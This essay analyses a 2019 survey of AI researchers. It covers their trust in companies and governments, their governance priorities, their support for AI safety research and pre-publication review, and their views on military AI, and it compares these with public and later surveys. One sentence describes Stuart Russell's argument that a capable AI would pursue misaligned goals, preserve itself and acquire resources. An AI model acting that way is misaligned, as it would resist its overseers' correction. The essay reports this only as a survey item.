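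Four of the seven Western tech companies scored about halfway between "not too much trust" and "a fair amount", Apple and Amazon scored close to "not too much", and Facebook scored well below that. The paper's abstract generously describes these scores as "moderate trust in most Western tech companies".

The team replaced "don't know" answers with an overall mean, which makes the scores of the least trusted bodies somewhat less certain, since a researcher in Toronto, for example, may have had no opinion of Tencent. If the team took that mean across all the bodies (about 1.2), the replacement raised the lowest scores and slightly understated the distrust. The paper does not give the number of "don't know" answers for each body.

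Dafoe's later affiliation with DeepMind probably had no effect on these results. The 2021 article declares no competing interests, and the respondents answered long before Zhang and colleagues listed him at DeepMind in 2022. DeepMind also scored almost the same as Google, which had the same parent company.

### Researchers and the American public

The comparison figures come from a survey of the American public that Zhang and Dafoe ran through the polling company YouGov in June 2018 and reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They asked about trust because people who distrusted the food industry and its regulators had been more likely to oppose genetically modified food, and studies of nanotechnology had found something similar. In their survey, however, people's trust in the bodies that build and manage AI did not predict whether they supported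 developing it.

Americans put the most confidence in university researchers and the US military, with half reporting at least "a fair amount" of confidence in the former and 49% in the latter. The table compares the public with the surveyed researchers who worked in the United States, which is fairer than comparing it with researchers worldwide.

| Body | Researchers in the US, 2019 | Public: to develop AI, 2018 | Public: to manage AI, 2018 |
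|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific organisations | 2.09 | – | 1.35 |
| Intergovernmental research organisation | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.86 | – | 1.35 |
| UN | 1.77 | – | 1.06 |
| Microsoft | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Google | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| US government | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.94 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 | – |
| Facebook | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

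The public and researchers differed most in their trust of the military. The public trusted it more than any company, while researchers trusted it less than any company in the table except Facebook. Zhang and colleagues point out that the military is one of the most trusted institutions in the United States, with 83% of adults confident that it acts in the public's interest. Many members of the public probably applied that general opinion to AI because they had little other information on the subject.

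The two groups trusted the US government about equally, so researchers were especially suspicious of the US military rather than of the government in general. In separate questions about particular kinds of military work, researchers were also more negative about weapons than about logistics.

The 17 respondents who had taken their first degree in the United States and rated its military gave it an average of 0.92, compared with the public's 1.56. That difference is larger than the margin of error (about ±0.4), even with so few people. Nationality could still explain some of the overall gap between researchers and the public, because many researchers who work in the United States grew up elsewhere.

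The two surveys also asked different questions. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public separately about confidence in each body to develop AI and to manage its development and use, leaving out combinations that made little sense, so the military's score is for developing AI and the UN's is for managing it. This difference probably matters little, because where the public rated the same body on both questions, the scores differ by at most 0.16, while researchers and the public differ by 0.83 on the military and 0.71 on the UN.

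A more serious difference is that the 2019 survey told researchers to assume that each body has power over AI, while the public's questions, as the two papers describe them, had no such instruction. An American could reasonably have more confidence in the military than in the UN because the military has money and engineers, without thinking that its intentions are better. Part of both gaps may therefore reflect the public's judgement of competence, which the researchers were supposed to ignore. The public also saw short descriptions of the less familiar bodies and answered more than a year earlier.

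OpenAI's structure changed between the two surveys, which makes its scores harder to compare. In the 2018 survey, the public gave "non-profit (e.g., OpenAI)" 1.44 for developing AI. In March 2019, six months before the researchers answered, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid of a business and a non-profit. The researchers also rated OpenAI by name, at 1.50, rather than as an example of a type of organisation.

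Zhang and colleagues also average the public's scores on the two questions for each company, but these averages contain an error or an unexplained adjustment. Facebook's is 0.78, lower than both of the scores it averages (0.85 and 0.91), so the separate scores are safer to use. The paper's overall figure for researchers' trust in technology companies is also misleading to compare with the public's. Researchers gave ten companies, three of them Chinese, an average of 0.98, while the public gave "tech companies" in general 1.44 and 1.33. Without the Chinese companies, the researchers' average is about 1.18.

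### Where respondents had studied and worked

Opinions of Chinese organisations depended heavily on where respondents had taken their first degree.

| Body | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 0.46 | 1.29 |
| Western companies | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| Chinese government | 0.14 | 1.30 |
| US government | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| UN | 1.73 | 1.85 |
| EU | 1.64 | 2.06 |
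| Intergovernmental research organisation | 2.13 | 2.09 |
| Partnership on AI | 2.13 | 1.80 |
| Scientific organisations | 1.92 | 2.21 |

The rows for companies combine 440 ratings from 159 people. Each of the other figures is based on only 12 to 27 people, so a difference of 0.3 or 0.4 in those rows could easily be due to chance. The difference in ratings of the Chinese government is far too large to be due to chance.

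Loyalty to the country where people studied explains only part of the pattern. Respondents with Chinese degrees trusted Chinese companies much more than respondents with American degrees did, but they also trusted Western companies more. Both groups trusted Western companies more than Chinese ones, by 0.71 points among the American-educated and 0.27 among the Chinese-educated. The difference between these gaps is statistically significant, but Zhang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, while their regression table lists it only as below 0.01 and the coefficient and standard error imply about 0.005.

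The higher trust among respondents educated in China seems to be mostly about companies and China, rather than a more generous use of the scale. Across all bodies, they gave scores about a third of a point higher than people with American or European degrees, but the table shows no such generosity towards the US government, the Partnership on AI or the intergovernmental organisation. They also distinguished between Chinese companies, giving Tencent 1.59 and Baidu 1.00.

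Very few respondents did research in China, so most of the Chinese-educated people in the survey were living abroad. Those who stayed in China may think differently. The only evidence on this is the trust ratings for the Chinese military, which the team asked about in 60 cases with people who worked in the United States and in six with people who did not. The average rating was 0.30 among the 60 and 0.38 among all 66, which implies an average of about 1.2 among the other six.

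A similar check on the EU shows no sign of home loyalty. Respondents with European degrees gave it 1.96, slightly less than the 2.15 from those with Asian degrees. But respondents with a European first degree rated the government of the country where they worked more highly than those with a North American first degree did, at 1.64 compared with 1.17.

Industry researchers did not trust companies more than academics did. They gave the seven Western companies an average score of about 1.1, compared with about 1.2 from academics, and the regression found no significant difference between the two groups. However, industry researchers were rating their competitors as well as their own employer, and the tables do not separate these ratings.

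### Neutral bodies or inactive ones?

Zhang and colleagues describe the most trusted bodies as "more neutral, scientific organizations" and add that they play a relatively small part in developing and managing AI. Researchers may value their neutrality, in which case giving them more power would put AI under organizations researchers trust. Or researchers may trust them because they have done too little in AI to disappoint anyone, in which case that trust might disappear if they gained more power.

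The suspicion that some bodies were trusted because they had been inactive fits the intergovernmental organisation best, because it did not exist. Respondents had to imagine an AI equivalent of CERN, the particle physics laboratory. An imaginary institution has no budget disputes, self-interested member states or scandals, whereas respondents knew Facebook from years of news about its handling of personal data. Respondents were asked to suppose that each body had great influence over AI, but it is hard to picture AAAI with the power of Google, and many people probably rated the AAAI they knew.

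Inactivity does not explain the rest of the ranking, however. OpenAI and DeepMind exist to build advanced AI, yet they scored well above Apple and Amazon, whose main business is something else. If doing little in AI earned trust, the order should have been the reverse. The EU was also far from passive. Its data protection law had applied to technology companies since 2018, and it scored higher than the UN, which had no comparable power over them. (The EU result is a little ambiguous, because the team meant the name to cover institutions such as universities within its borders, but respondents saw only "The European Union".)

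Neutrality is also an imperfect explanation, because AAAI is a society of AI researchers, whose members have their own interests in funding and in freedom from regulation. A simpler explanation for its score is that researchers trust people like themselves. Academics gave scientific organisations 2.17 and industry researchers gave them 1.77, which offers some support for this. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce, although only 25 industry researchers answered. Familiarity could also explain why OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than other companies, since they publish at the conferences from which the team drew its sample. But academics and industry researchers rated the imaginary CERN for AI almost equally, at 2.07 and 2.03, so belonging to the academic world can't fully explain whom respondents trusted.

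Companies including Facebook and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI, yet it scored 1.89, about one point above Amazon and 1.3 above Facebook. Respondents seem either to have trusted companies more when they worked with academics and civil society groups, or to have trusted the Partnership because it was a forum that could not build or sell anything.

On balance, the bodies' motives explain the ranking better than their inactivity in AI does. Those at the bottom mostly have aims, such as profit or military advantage, that could conflict with the public's, while those at the top have no obvious aims of this kind or share the researchers' aims. The survey could have tested this more directly by including university researchers, as the 2018 survey did. They are very active in AI and have no shareholders, so they would score low if respondents based their trust on inactivity and high if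 they based it on motive. The result would still have been hard to interpret, because most respondents would have been rating themselves.

### Surveys since 2019

No later survey seems to have repeated this question with the same list of organisations. The closest evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys from the second half of 2024, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew found the experts through the speaker and author lists of 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. It did not weight the experts' answers and cautions that the results represent only the experts who replied.

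A chapter of that report, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), reports that 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The public was slightly more doubtful, at 62% and 59%. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this was one area where experts and the public agreed.

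Pew's results are compatible with those of 2019, when researchers and the public also gave the US government similar scores. The two groups disagreed mainly about the military and the UN, which do not feature in Pew's results on confidence. But comparing the surveys cannot show whether experts' trust has risen or fallen. Pew asked whether the government could regulate "effectively", which includes the competence that the 2019 question was meant to exclude. Pew also reports percentages of respondents, while Zhang and colleagues report average scores.

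In 2024, Pew found that 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The 2019 survey showed no such division. The commercial stakes had grown a great deal in between, and people whose employers were competing to sell AI products may have become more inclined to defend the industry. The difference could also come from the wording of the questions. Pew asked about American companies as a whole, which invites employees to think of their own, while GovAI asked about companies by name, and an industry researcher would not have worked for most of them.

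In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed researchers about their values, their hopes for AI and the role they saw for the public's voice. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) introduced that survey. The team's later paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), draws on responses from more than 4,000 researchers, which the team believes makes it the largest survey of its kind. Their work again suggests a division by employer. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of researchers in industry thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics sided with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to obtain the creator's explicit permission. This is only indirect evidence about trust, because a person can favour strict rules for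 companies without distrusting them.

Distrust of government can also coexist with openness to regulation. In the Pew surveys, 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers and the public what governments should do about AI that could have experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to 2, researchers were neutral about regulating such systems now (−0.09), while the public was in favour (0.81). Yet researchers firmly rejected never regulating them (−1.17). GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of opinion research, similarly finds that the public in many countries generally supports managing AI carefully but has low to middling trust in the governments and companies that would have to do it.

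Trust in a government also depends on who is running it. In Pew's 2024 survey, taken under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew survey from March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the government on AI. The wording may have differed, but the reversal is hard to explain without the change of president. The Next Web also reports newer figures for the public as a whole. 67% now have little or no confidence in the government on AI, and the share who doubt companies is still 59%.

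The researchers answered the survey in 2019, during Trump's first term, so their score of 0.94 for the US government may partly reflect their views of his administration. Since then, Facebook has become Meta, and Google has merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Anthropic, now one of the leading developers, was not on the survey's list because it did not yet exist.

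## Which problems respondents wanted managed, and how much priority they gave AI safety

Before the trust question, respondents rated the problems that those organisations might have to deal with. The team asked how important it was, over the next ten years, for technology companies and governments to "carefully manage" each of 13 issues. Each person saw five of them, chosen at random, and scored them on a slider from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important"). Zhang and Dafoe had put a similar question to the American public in 2018. Zhang and colleagues report these averages:

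| Issue | Researchers | US public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and transparent AI in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 | +0.06 |
| Safe autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 | +0.02 |
| Critical AI failures, such as a power cut lasting days or a trillion-dollar market crash | 2.57 | 2.47 | +0.10 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 | −0.07 |
| AI-assisted surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties | 2.53 | 2.56 | −0.03 |
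| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 | 2.53 | −0.06 |
| Treaties against the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 | −0.11 |
| Accurate and transparent AI for medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 | −0.07 |
| AI cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 | −0.19 |
| AI that is safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 2.35 | 2.55 | −0.20 |
| A good standard of living for people who lose their jobs to automation | 2.27 | 2.50 | −0.23 |
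| Fair and transparent AI in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 | −0.36 |
| Risks from US-China competition over AI | 1.77 | 2.52 | −0.75 |

Most of the researchers' scores are close to 2.5, halfway between "somewhat important" and "very important".

### What so flat a ranking can show

The researchers' top five were bias in criminal justice, safe autonomous vehicles, critical system failures, data privacy and mass surveillance, but only 0.06 separates the first from the fifth. With about 165 ratings per issue, two scores have to differ by about 0.14 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The first eight issues are therefore roughly tied, and a second survey of the same population could easily produce a different top five. In a regression that compared the issues, only the bottom four stood out after correction for multiple tests. (The caption names critical system failure as the issue the others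 were compared with, but the coefficients fit only if it was autonomous vehicles.)

The question gave respondents little reason to choose between issues. Nearly every item describes something that few people would oppose, and anyone who thought all five issues on the screen mattered a great deal could give each a 3. Asking respondents to divide a fixed number of points among the issues, as they divided 100% in the question about the effects of human-level machine intelligence, would have produced an order of priorities.

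The public's scores are even closer together, with only 0.15 between the highest and the lowest. Zhang and colleagues see "considerable overlap" between the two groups, partly because three issues (privacy, surveillance and autonomous vehicles) appear in both top fives. But two lists of five chosen at random from the 13 issues would share three or more about a quarter of the time.

The scores show that researchers thought companies and governments had work to do on almost everything in the list. They also show a few clear distinctions among the lower-scoring items. The best example is the pair of items on fairness, which have the same wording except that one concerns hiring and the other criminal justice. Researchers scored hiring 0.41 lower, perhaps because they thought a lost job offer was less serious than a wrongful prison sentence. The public scored the two almost equally.

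Some differences between groups of researchers are much larger than the differences between the top issues. Researchers with a European first degree gave surveillance their highest score (2.81), while those with a Chinese first degree gave it their lowest (2.10). The Chinese figure comes from only 27 people, but the 0.71 gap is about twice what chance would usually produce. Researchers in industry rated data privacy higher than academics did (2.71 against 2.50), although their employers would bear much of the cost of protecting it.

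Men scored the issues 0.28 lower on average than women and people of other genders. About nine in ten respondents were men, so a sample with equal numbers of men and women would have given scores about 0.1 higher. Zhang and colleagues estimated one average gap for all 13 issues, which can't show whether men scored each issue lower, though they write that men gave lower scores "across the board".

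### Where researchers and the public disagreed

According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers placed significantly less importance than the public on value alignment, unemployment caused by technology, and bias in hiring. Cyber attacks belong on this list too, because the gap of 0.19 is almost the same as for value alignment and the standard errors are slightly smaller. They also report that researchers gave slightly more importance to critical failures (by 0.10), criminal justice (0.06) and autonomous vehicles (0.02), but these gaps could all be due to chance.

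The paper's short labels can mislead. "Technological unemployment" stands for an item about guaranteeing a good standard of living to people who lose their jobs to automation. Researchers would have scored the item low if they feared mass unemployment but opposed such a guarantee, or if they expected few job losses within ten years, an expectation that would fit the group's forecasts.

"Value alignment" refers to making sure that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Read literally, this includes safe cars and systems that do not crash the stock market, yet it scored more than 0.2 below either of those. Respondents may have found a broad aim less pressing than a concrete danger. They may also have taken "aligned with human values" to be about the distant future, which would matter less in a question about the next ten years. The survey data can't distinguish between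 these explanations.

### Competition between the United States and China

The lowest score, 1.77 for the risks of US-China competition, is the only one below "somewhat important". Zhang and colleagues suggest that their wording may have caused the low score, because respondents may have believed that the risks were real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help. They repeated this suggestion in a shorter 2022 version of the paper.

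The low trust scores for the American and Chinese governments give this some support, since respondents might not have wanted either to manage the rivalry between them. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would also need both governments' agreement, and that item scored 2.47. Governments also do much of the surveillance that researchers wanted controlled, and that item scored 2.53. If respondents had based their answers on doubts about management by governments, these scores should have been lower too.

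The 0.75 gap between researchers and the public on China makes the comparison look more useful than it is. Americans gave every issue about 2.5, so their 2.52 for China doesn't show particular concern about it. The gap is so wide because only the researchers rated China much differently from the other issues.

The answers also depended on where people had studied:

| First degree | Mean score | Number of people |
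|---|---|---|
| China | 2.26 | 17 |
| United States | 1.90 | 39 |
| Europe | 1.59 | 42 |

The difference between the Chinese and American groups could be due to chance, but the difference between the Chinese and European groups probably isn't. The 47 people with a first degree from Asia averaged 1.84, which implies an average of about 1.6 for the 30 who studied in Asia outside China, the same as the European figure. Researchers from outside China and the United States may have thought the rivalry was not their concern. All the respondents read the same sentence, so its wording can explain the difference between them only if they understood it differently.

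This is still only part of the explanation, because researchers educated in the United States scored the item 0.6 below the American public and lower than any other issue. The item's vagueness may have mattered more than the phrase Zhang and colleagues blame. Most of the other items name a particular harm or use of AI, while this one refers to unspecified "risks". Respondents had to decide whether that meant an arms race, careless work by laboratories in a hurry, or America losing its lead. Those who chose the last reading and did not care which country was ahead could reasonably have given a low score. Some may also have feared that "managing" competition meant fewer visas and less joint research. The wording therefore probably contributed, but I doubt it explains the whole result. The team could have tested its effect by asking half the respondents how serious the risks were and the other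 half how important it was to manage them.

### Familiarity with AI safety and its priority

Later in the questionnaire, respondents read a short description of AI safety research and rated their familiarity with it from 0 to 4. They then said whether people and institutions should give it more or less priority than they did at the time. Zhang and colleagues give the raw counts for 284 people in the preprint of the governance paper.

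| Familiarity | Share | Priority relative to 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not familiar at all) | 3% | Much less | 1% |
| 1 | 25% | Less | 4% |
| 2 | 32% | About the same | 24% |
| 3 | 25% | More | 38% |
| 4 (very familiar) | 15% | Much more | 30% |
| | | Don't know | 3% |

On the familiarity scale, the 3% who chose 0 are roughly the people who had never heard of AI safety, and the 15% who chose 4 are roughly those who had worked on it. The questionnaire gave these only as examples of what 0 and 4 might mean, so someone who had read a lot about AI safety but never worked on it could have chosen 4. The questionnaire also described AI safety so broadly that someone who had studied how to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier could fairly claim to have worked on it, even with no interest in controlling very advanced machines.

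Most respondents (68%) wanted AI safety to have more or much more priority, and only 5% wanted it to have less. People unfamiliar with AI safety also tended to want more. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"), the simplest regression predicts an answer of 0.7 for someone with no familiarity and 1.1 for someone with the highest familiarity, and this difference was not significant after correction. Gender made a larger difference, with men answering about half a point lower than women and people of other genders in a model that accounted for education and workplace.

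People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take the survey, but familiarity with the subject was only weakly linked to the priority respondents gave it. If respondents were one step more familiar with it than non-respondents, this would have raised the average answer by only about 0.1. People who were worried about AI without knowing the research could still have biased the results.

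### Two definitions of AI safety

Zhang and colleagues compare the 68% with 47% in 2016. Their published article gives 49% for the 2016 survey, and the original paper by Grace and colleagues gives 48%, with 12% wanting less. Nobody explains these differences, but they hardly matter next to a rise of about 20 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise of that size, even if only 100 people had answered in 2016. A more serious problem is that the question changed between the surveys. The 2016 wording below comes from AI Impacts.

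| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim of the research | To minimise the potential risks of AI systems | To make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend |
| What does not count | Research aimed mainly at better capabilities, and any reduction in risk that better capabilities bring anyway | No exclusions |
| Example in both | Making algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness and not to improve capabilities | Making algorithms interpretable to people |
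| Other examples | Long-term existential risks from AI; formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification); policy research on maximising the public benefits of AI | Coping with unfamiliar data or with inputs designed to fool the system; matching a system's behaviour to its operator's true intentions |
| Who should set the priority | Society | For instance, the technology industry, the academic field and governments |

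The 2019 description of AI safety research is easier to support. The 2016 description excluded work on making AI more capable, so more safety research could mean less of the work most respondents did. The 2019 description included robustness, which any company selling an image classifier also wants, so a researcher could ask for more safety research without believing that AI was dangerous.

The 2019 version also dropped existential risk from the examples. Researchers who thought the subject was science fiction had a reason to answer "about the same" or "less" in 2016, but the 2019 examples covered only technical problems that many of their colleagues already worked on. The effects of the other changes are harder to judge. Some respondents may have liked the 2016 example about public benefits, so removing it could have lowered support.

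Another 2016 question shows how much answers can depend on what people are asked to judge. AI Impacts and its collaborators showed some respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system would pursue its goals even if they did not quite match human values, and would try to preserve itself and acquire resources to achieve them. According to AI Impacts, two thirds thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but only a third thought it was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. The GovAI papers print no equivalent question from 2019, so it is unclear how many of the 68% had this danger in mind.

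Zhang and colleagues write that their results "demonstrate significant growth" in the priority researchers gave to safety, but they concede that the different definitions may have caused the increase. If that is possible, "demonstrate" is too strong.

### What the later surveys add

AI Impacts' series is a better guide to whether opinion changed. In its 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have more priority, about the same as in 2022. The 2023 figure is not perfectly comparable with the 2016 one, because the team had by then written a newer version of the question (they call the 2016 definition the "old version"). The 2022 result is probably more comparable, because that survey stayed close to the 2016 one.

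If the 2022 respondents read the old definition, support rose by about 20 points between 2016 and 2022, and GovAI's wording can't explain the rise. That makes a real change of opinion likely, but it doesn't show how much of it had happened by the autumn of 2019. If support grew at a steady pace, it would have reached about 60% by then under the old definition, and the new wording would account for the other eight points. But the whole rise could have come before GovAI's survey, or most of it afterwards, in which case the easier definition would have raised the 2019 figure before opinion had changed much.

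The 2019, 2022 and 2023 surveys each asked for a comparison with current practice, and safety research grew over those years, so the similar figures also don't show that researchers wanted the same amount of safety work throughout. Someone who wanted twice as much in 2019 and got it would have answered "about the same" in 2023 unless they had come to want more.

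## What respondents would publish and what military work they would refuse

Researchers give up little by saying that AI safety deserves more priority. The team also asked respondents about choices that could put them at a disadvantage, such as withholding part of a paper or refusing a project that their employer had accepted.

### Review before publication

In 2019 AI researchers were arguing about GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI announced that February. OpenAI feared malicious uses, so it released only a small version with the paper. It released the full model about eight months later, just after the survey's main round. The next year NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement on the effects of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

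Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions, including companies and governments, should practise "pre-publication review". They defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that might do harm. The lead and senior authors must take part, the discussion must last at least an hour, and it must be able to change the outcome, for instance by keeping part of the research unpublished. They also told respondents to consider how much of researchers' time this would take.

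Of the 373 people who answered, 20% agreed strongly, 39% agreed somewhat, 19% disagreed somewhat, 14% disagreed strongly, and 6% did not know. There was no neutral option, so people with weak opinions had to take a side, and about two thirds of supporters chose "somewhat". The threshold for review, "some chance" of adverse impacts, was also vague. Almost any paper meets it, so some respondents may have pictured an hour-long meeting for every paper and others a rare precaution for dangerous ones.

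Support for review was higher among people who knew AI safety research well and among those who wanted it prioritized more, though neither link was strong (the coefficients were 0.15 and 0.26, on a scale four points wide). If safety-minded researchers were overrepresented among the respondents, this therefore probably raised support only slightly.

### How the same people could favour openness

The team also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. Each respondent rated three of them on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant researchers "are encouraged to share", and a 4 meant they "need a very strong reason not to share".

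| Part of the research | Mean (0 to 5) |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

For the high-level description, 84% chose the top answer, but only 22% did so for the trained model.

At least 43% of respondents must have supported both openness and review, since the 84% who supported openness and the 59% who supported review add up to 143%. This assumes that the people who rated high-level descriptions were typical of the rest.

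These views are compatible because reviewers can withhold one part of a project and release the rest. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 when it published the paper but withheld the full model. A description of a method lets other scientists check and extend the idea, but anyone who wants to misuse it must still collect data and pay for training. People can use a trained model immediately, and its developer can't recall it once they have copied it. Someone who thinks researchers need "a very strong reason not to share" also needs a way to decide whether a reason is strong enough, and a review provides one.

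The regressions support this reading. Respondents who wanted AI safety to have higher priority were more likely to favour review, but they did not want less sharing than other respondents. Respondents who knew the safety research well did not want less sharing either.

The low figure for trained models, 22%, means that few respondents insisted on releasing them. It doesn't measure how many would have wanted to withhold one, because the scale had no option for "this should not be shared". A respondent who thought a dangerous model should stay secret could only choose something like "it's completely up to the researchers".

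The reasons for holding back are also unknown. A company may keep a model because it is valuable, and a university group may not want the work of maintaining a public copy. Industry researchers gave trained models a mean rating of 3.05, compared with 3.54 from academics. That would fit a commercial motive, but with seven comparisons a gap of that size could be chance. The regional difference is less likely to be chance. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave trained models a mean of 4.04, compared with 3.29 for Europe and 3.16 for North America.

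### Publication practice in 2026

NeurIPS still checks papers for ethical problems, but it has dropped the separate statement. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) requires every author to complete a checklist covering ethics and effects on society, and makes a "broader impacts" section optional. Authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. Volunteers then examine papers for ethical concerns. In its call for these reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to take up to five papers, mostly within two weeks in July.

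This is less than respondents endorsed in 2019. The survey described a discussion among a paper's authors, whereas the conference's ethics reviewers are outsiders who see the finished paper. NeurIPS also lets authors post preprints online, so a paper may already be public when an ethics reviewer reads it. The conference can still refuse to present the work, but by then it may be too late to keep a dangerous detail private.

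Some companies have stricter procedures, though for a different purpose. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who gave the company's competitive position as the reason. As in pre-publication review, senior people can stop a paper. But the 2019 question was about the ethics of publishing, so the 59% isn't evidence of support for an embargo that protects a product.

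Developers also seem to have become less open about the parts that respondents insisted least on sharing. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that developers on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, were releasing or describing their training data less often. In its sample, the share of models with no documented licence rose from 17% in the period up to 2022 to 31% in 2025.

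Researchers usually need a paper's code and data to verify its experiments, whereas they can check a proof from the text alone. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) estimates that 94% of papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024 were empirical, so withholding code and data makes most of this research harder to check. Respondents thought authors should be encouraged to share both, but most did not consider it a duty.

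*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes an alternative to either releasing a model or hiding it. Outside scientists could use sensitive AI systems through a monitored online service after proving their identity, and would lose access if they showed dangerous intent. The paper concedes that restricting access concentrates power and that wide access may help people develop defences faster, but argues that for some risks, such as biological ones, openness may still help attackers more than defenders. The 2019 scale did not include this kind of monitored access because it covered only sharing with the public.

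The NeurIPS handbook also rules out research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Most of the 2019 respondents would probably have approved of this rule, but it covers little of what worried Google's staff in 2018. Both traffic planners and drone operators can use software that recognises vehicles in video, and its developers can honestly say that killing people is not its primary goal.

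### Three kinds of military work

The team asked whether respondents supported or opposed researchers in the country where they worked developing three technologies for its armed forces or intelligence agencies. One was lethal autonomous weapons, defined as systems that can target and fire on their own after a human activates them. The others were surveillance tools that help intelligence agencies analyse images, video, sound and text, and logistics software for storing, buying and transporting weapons and food. Each respondent saw questions about two of the three.

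| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neither | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Somewhat support | 7% | 22% | 24% |
| Strongly support | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Don't know or no answer | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Mean (−2 to 2) | −1.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

Respondents had little trust in their countries' militaries, but they did not oppose all military work. About three times as many supported the logistics work as opposed it, even though the question listed weapons among the cargo. They objected mainly to weapons that select human targets on their own.

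Zhang and colleagues describe the average of −0.3 for surveillance as very weak opposition, but respondents were divided, with 41% opposed and more than a quarter in favour. An agency hiring from this group would find many willing researchers, but also many who would object to their colleagues doing the work.

Academics and industry researchers opposed weapons work almost equally (−1.31 and −1.29), so opposition was not limited to people whose employers would never receive a weapons contract. Answers differed more by place of study. On surveillance, respondents with a first degree from China averaged 0.21 and those with one from Europe −0.52. Most of the Chinese-educated respondents worked abroad, so they were usually judging work for another country's intelligence agencies. Like the others, the Chinese-educated group opposed autonomous weapons, but less strongly (−0.89).

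### What opponents said they would do

Anyone who opposed a type of work was then asked to suppose that their own organisation had decided to do this research, and to select every action they would take. The table gives the answers for autonomous weapons, with surveillance for comparison.

| Action | Opponents of weapons work | Everyone asked about weapons | Everyone asked about surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
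| Actively avoid the project | 75% | 55% | 29% |
| Express concern to a superior | 69% | 51% | 29% |
| Sign a petition | 61% | 45% | 25% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 31% | 11% |
| Join a public protest | 40% | 29% | 13% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 25% | 14% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 25% | 13% |

Only 1% of the opponents of weapons work said they would do nothing.

The 42% and the 31% describe the same people, first as a share of the 225 respondents who went on to the follow-up, then as a share of all 306 who saw the weapons question. The 225 make up 74% of the 306, which matches the 58% who were strongly opposed plus the 16% who were somewhat opposed, and 42% of 74% is 31%.

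The 31% figure is based on the assumption that nobody who skipped the follow-up would resign. That is probably true of most of them, but someone could be neutral about weapons research elsewhere and still refuse to work in a laboratory that did it. The share of respondents who would say they intend to resign may therefore be slightly higher than 31%.

It is much less certain that 31% would leave. "Resign or threaten to resign" combines two different acts, because an employee can withdraw a threat and keep the salary. Four in five respondents also worked in academia, where many had no reason to expect their department to start building weapons. People can more easily say they would resign when they don't expect to face that choice.

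### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

In 2018 Google chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's computer-vision project, after some of its employees objected. When the team asked respondents about this decision, 38% strongly supported it, 21% somewhat supported it, 23% were neutral and 9% opposed it.

Support for the withdrawal was therefore higher than opposition to surveillance work, although Maven's image analysis had more in common with surveillance than with autonomous weapons. The wording of the question may have raised support, because it mentioned that some employees had "voiced ethical concerns" but gave no reason for keeping the contract. Some respondents may have been endorsing the employees' right to object rather than the objection itself.

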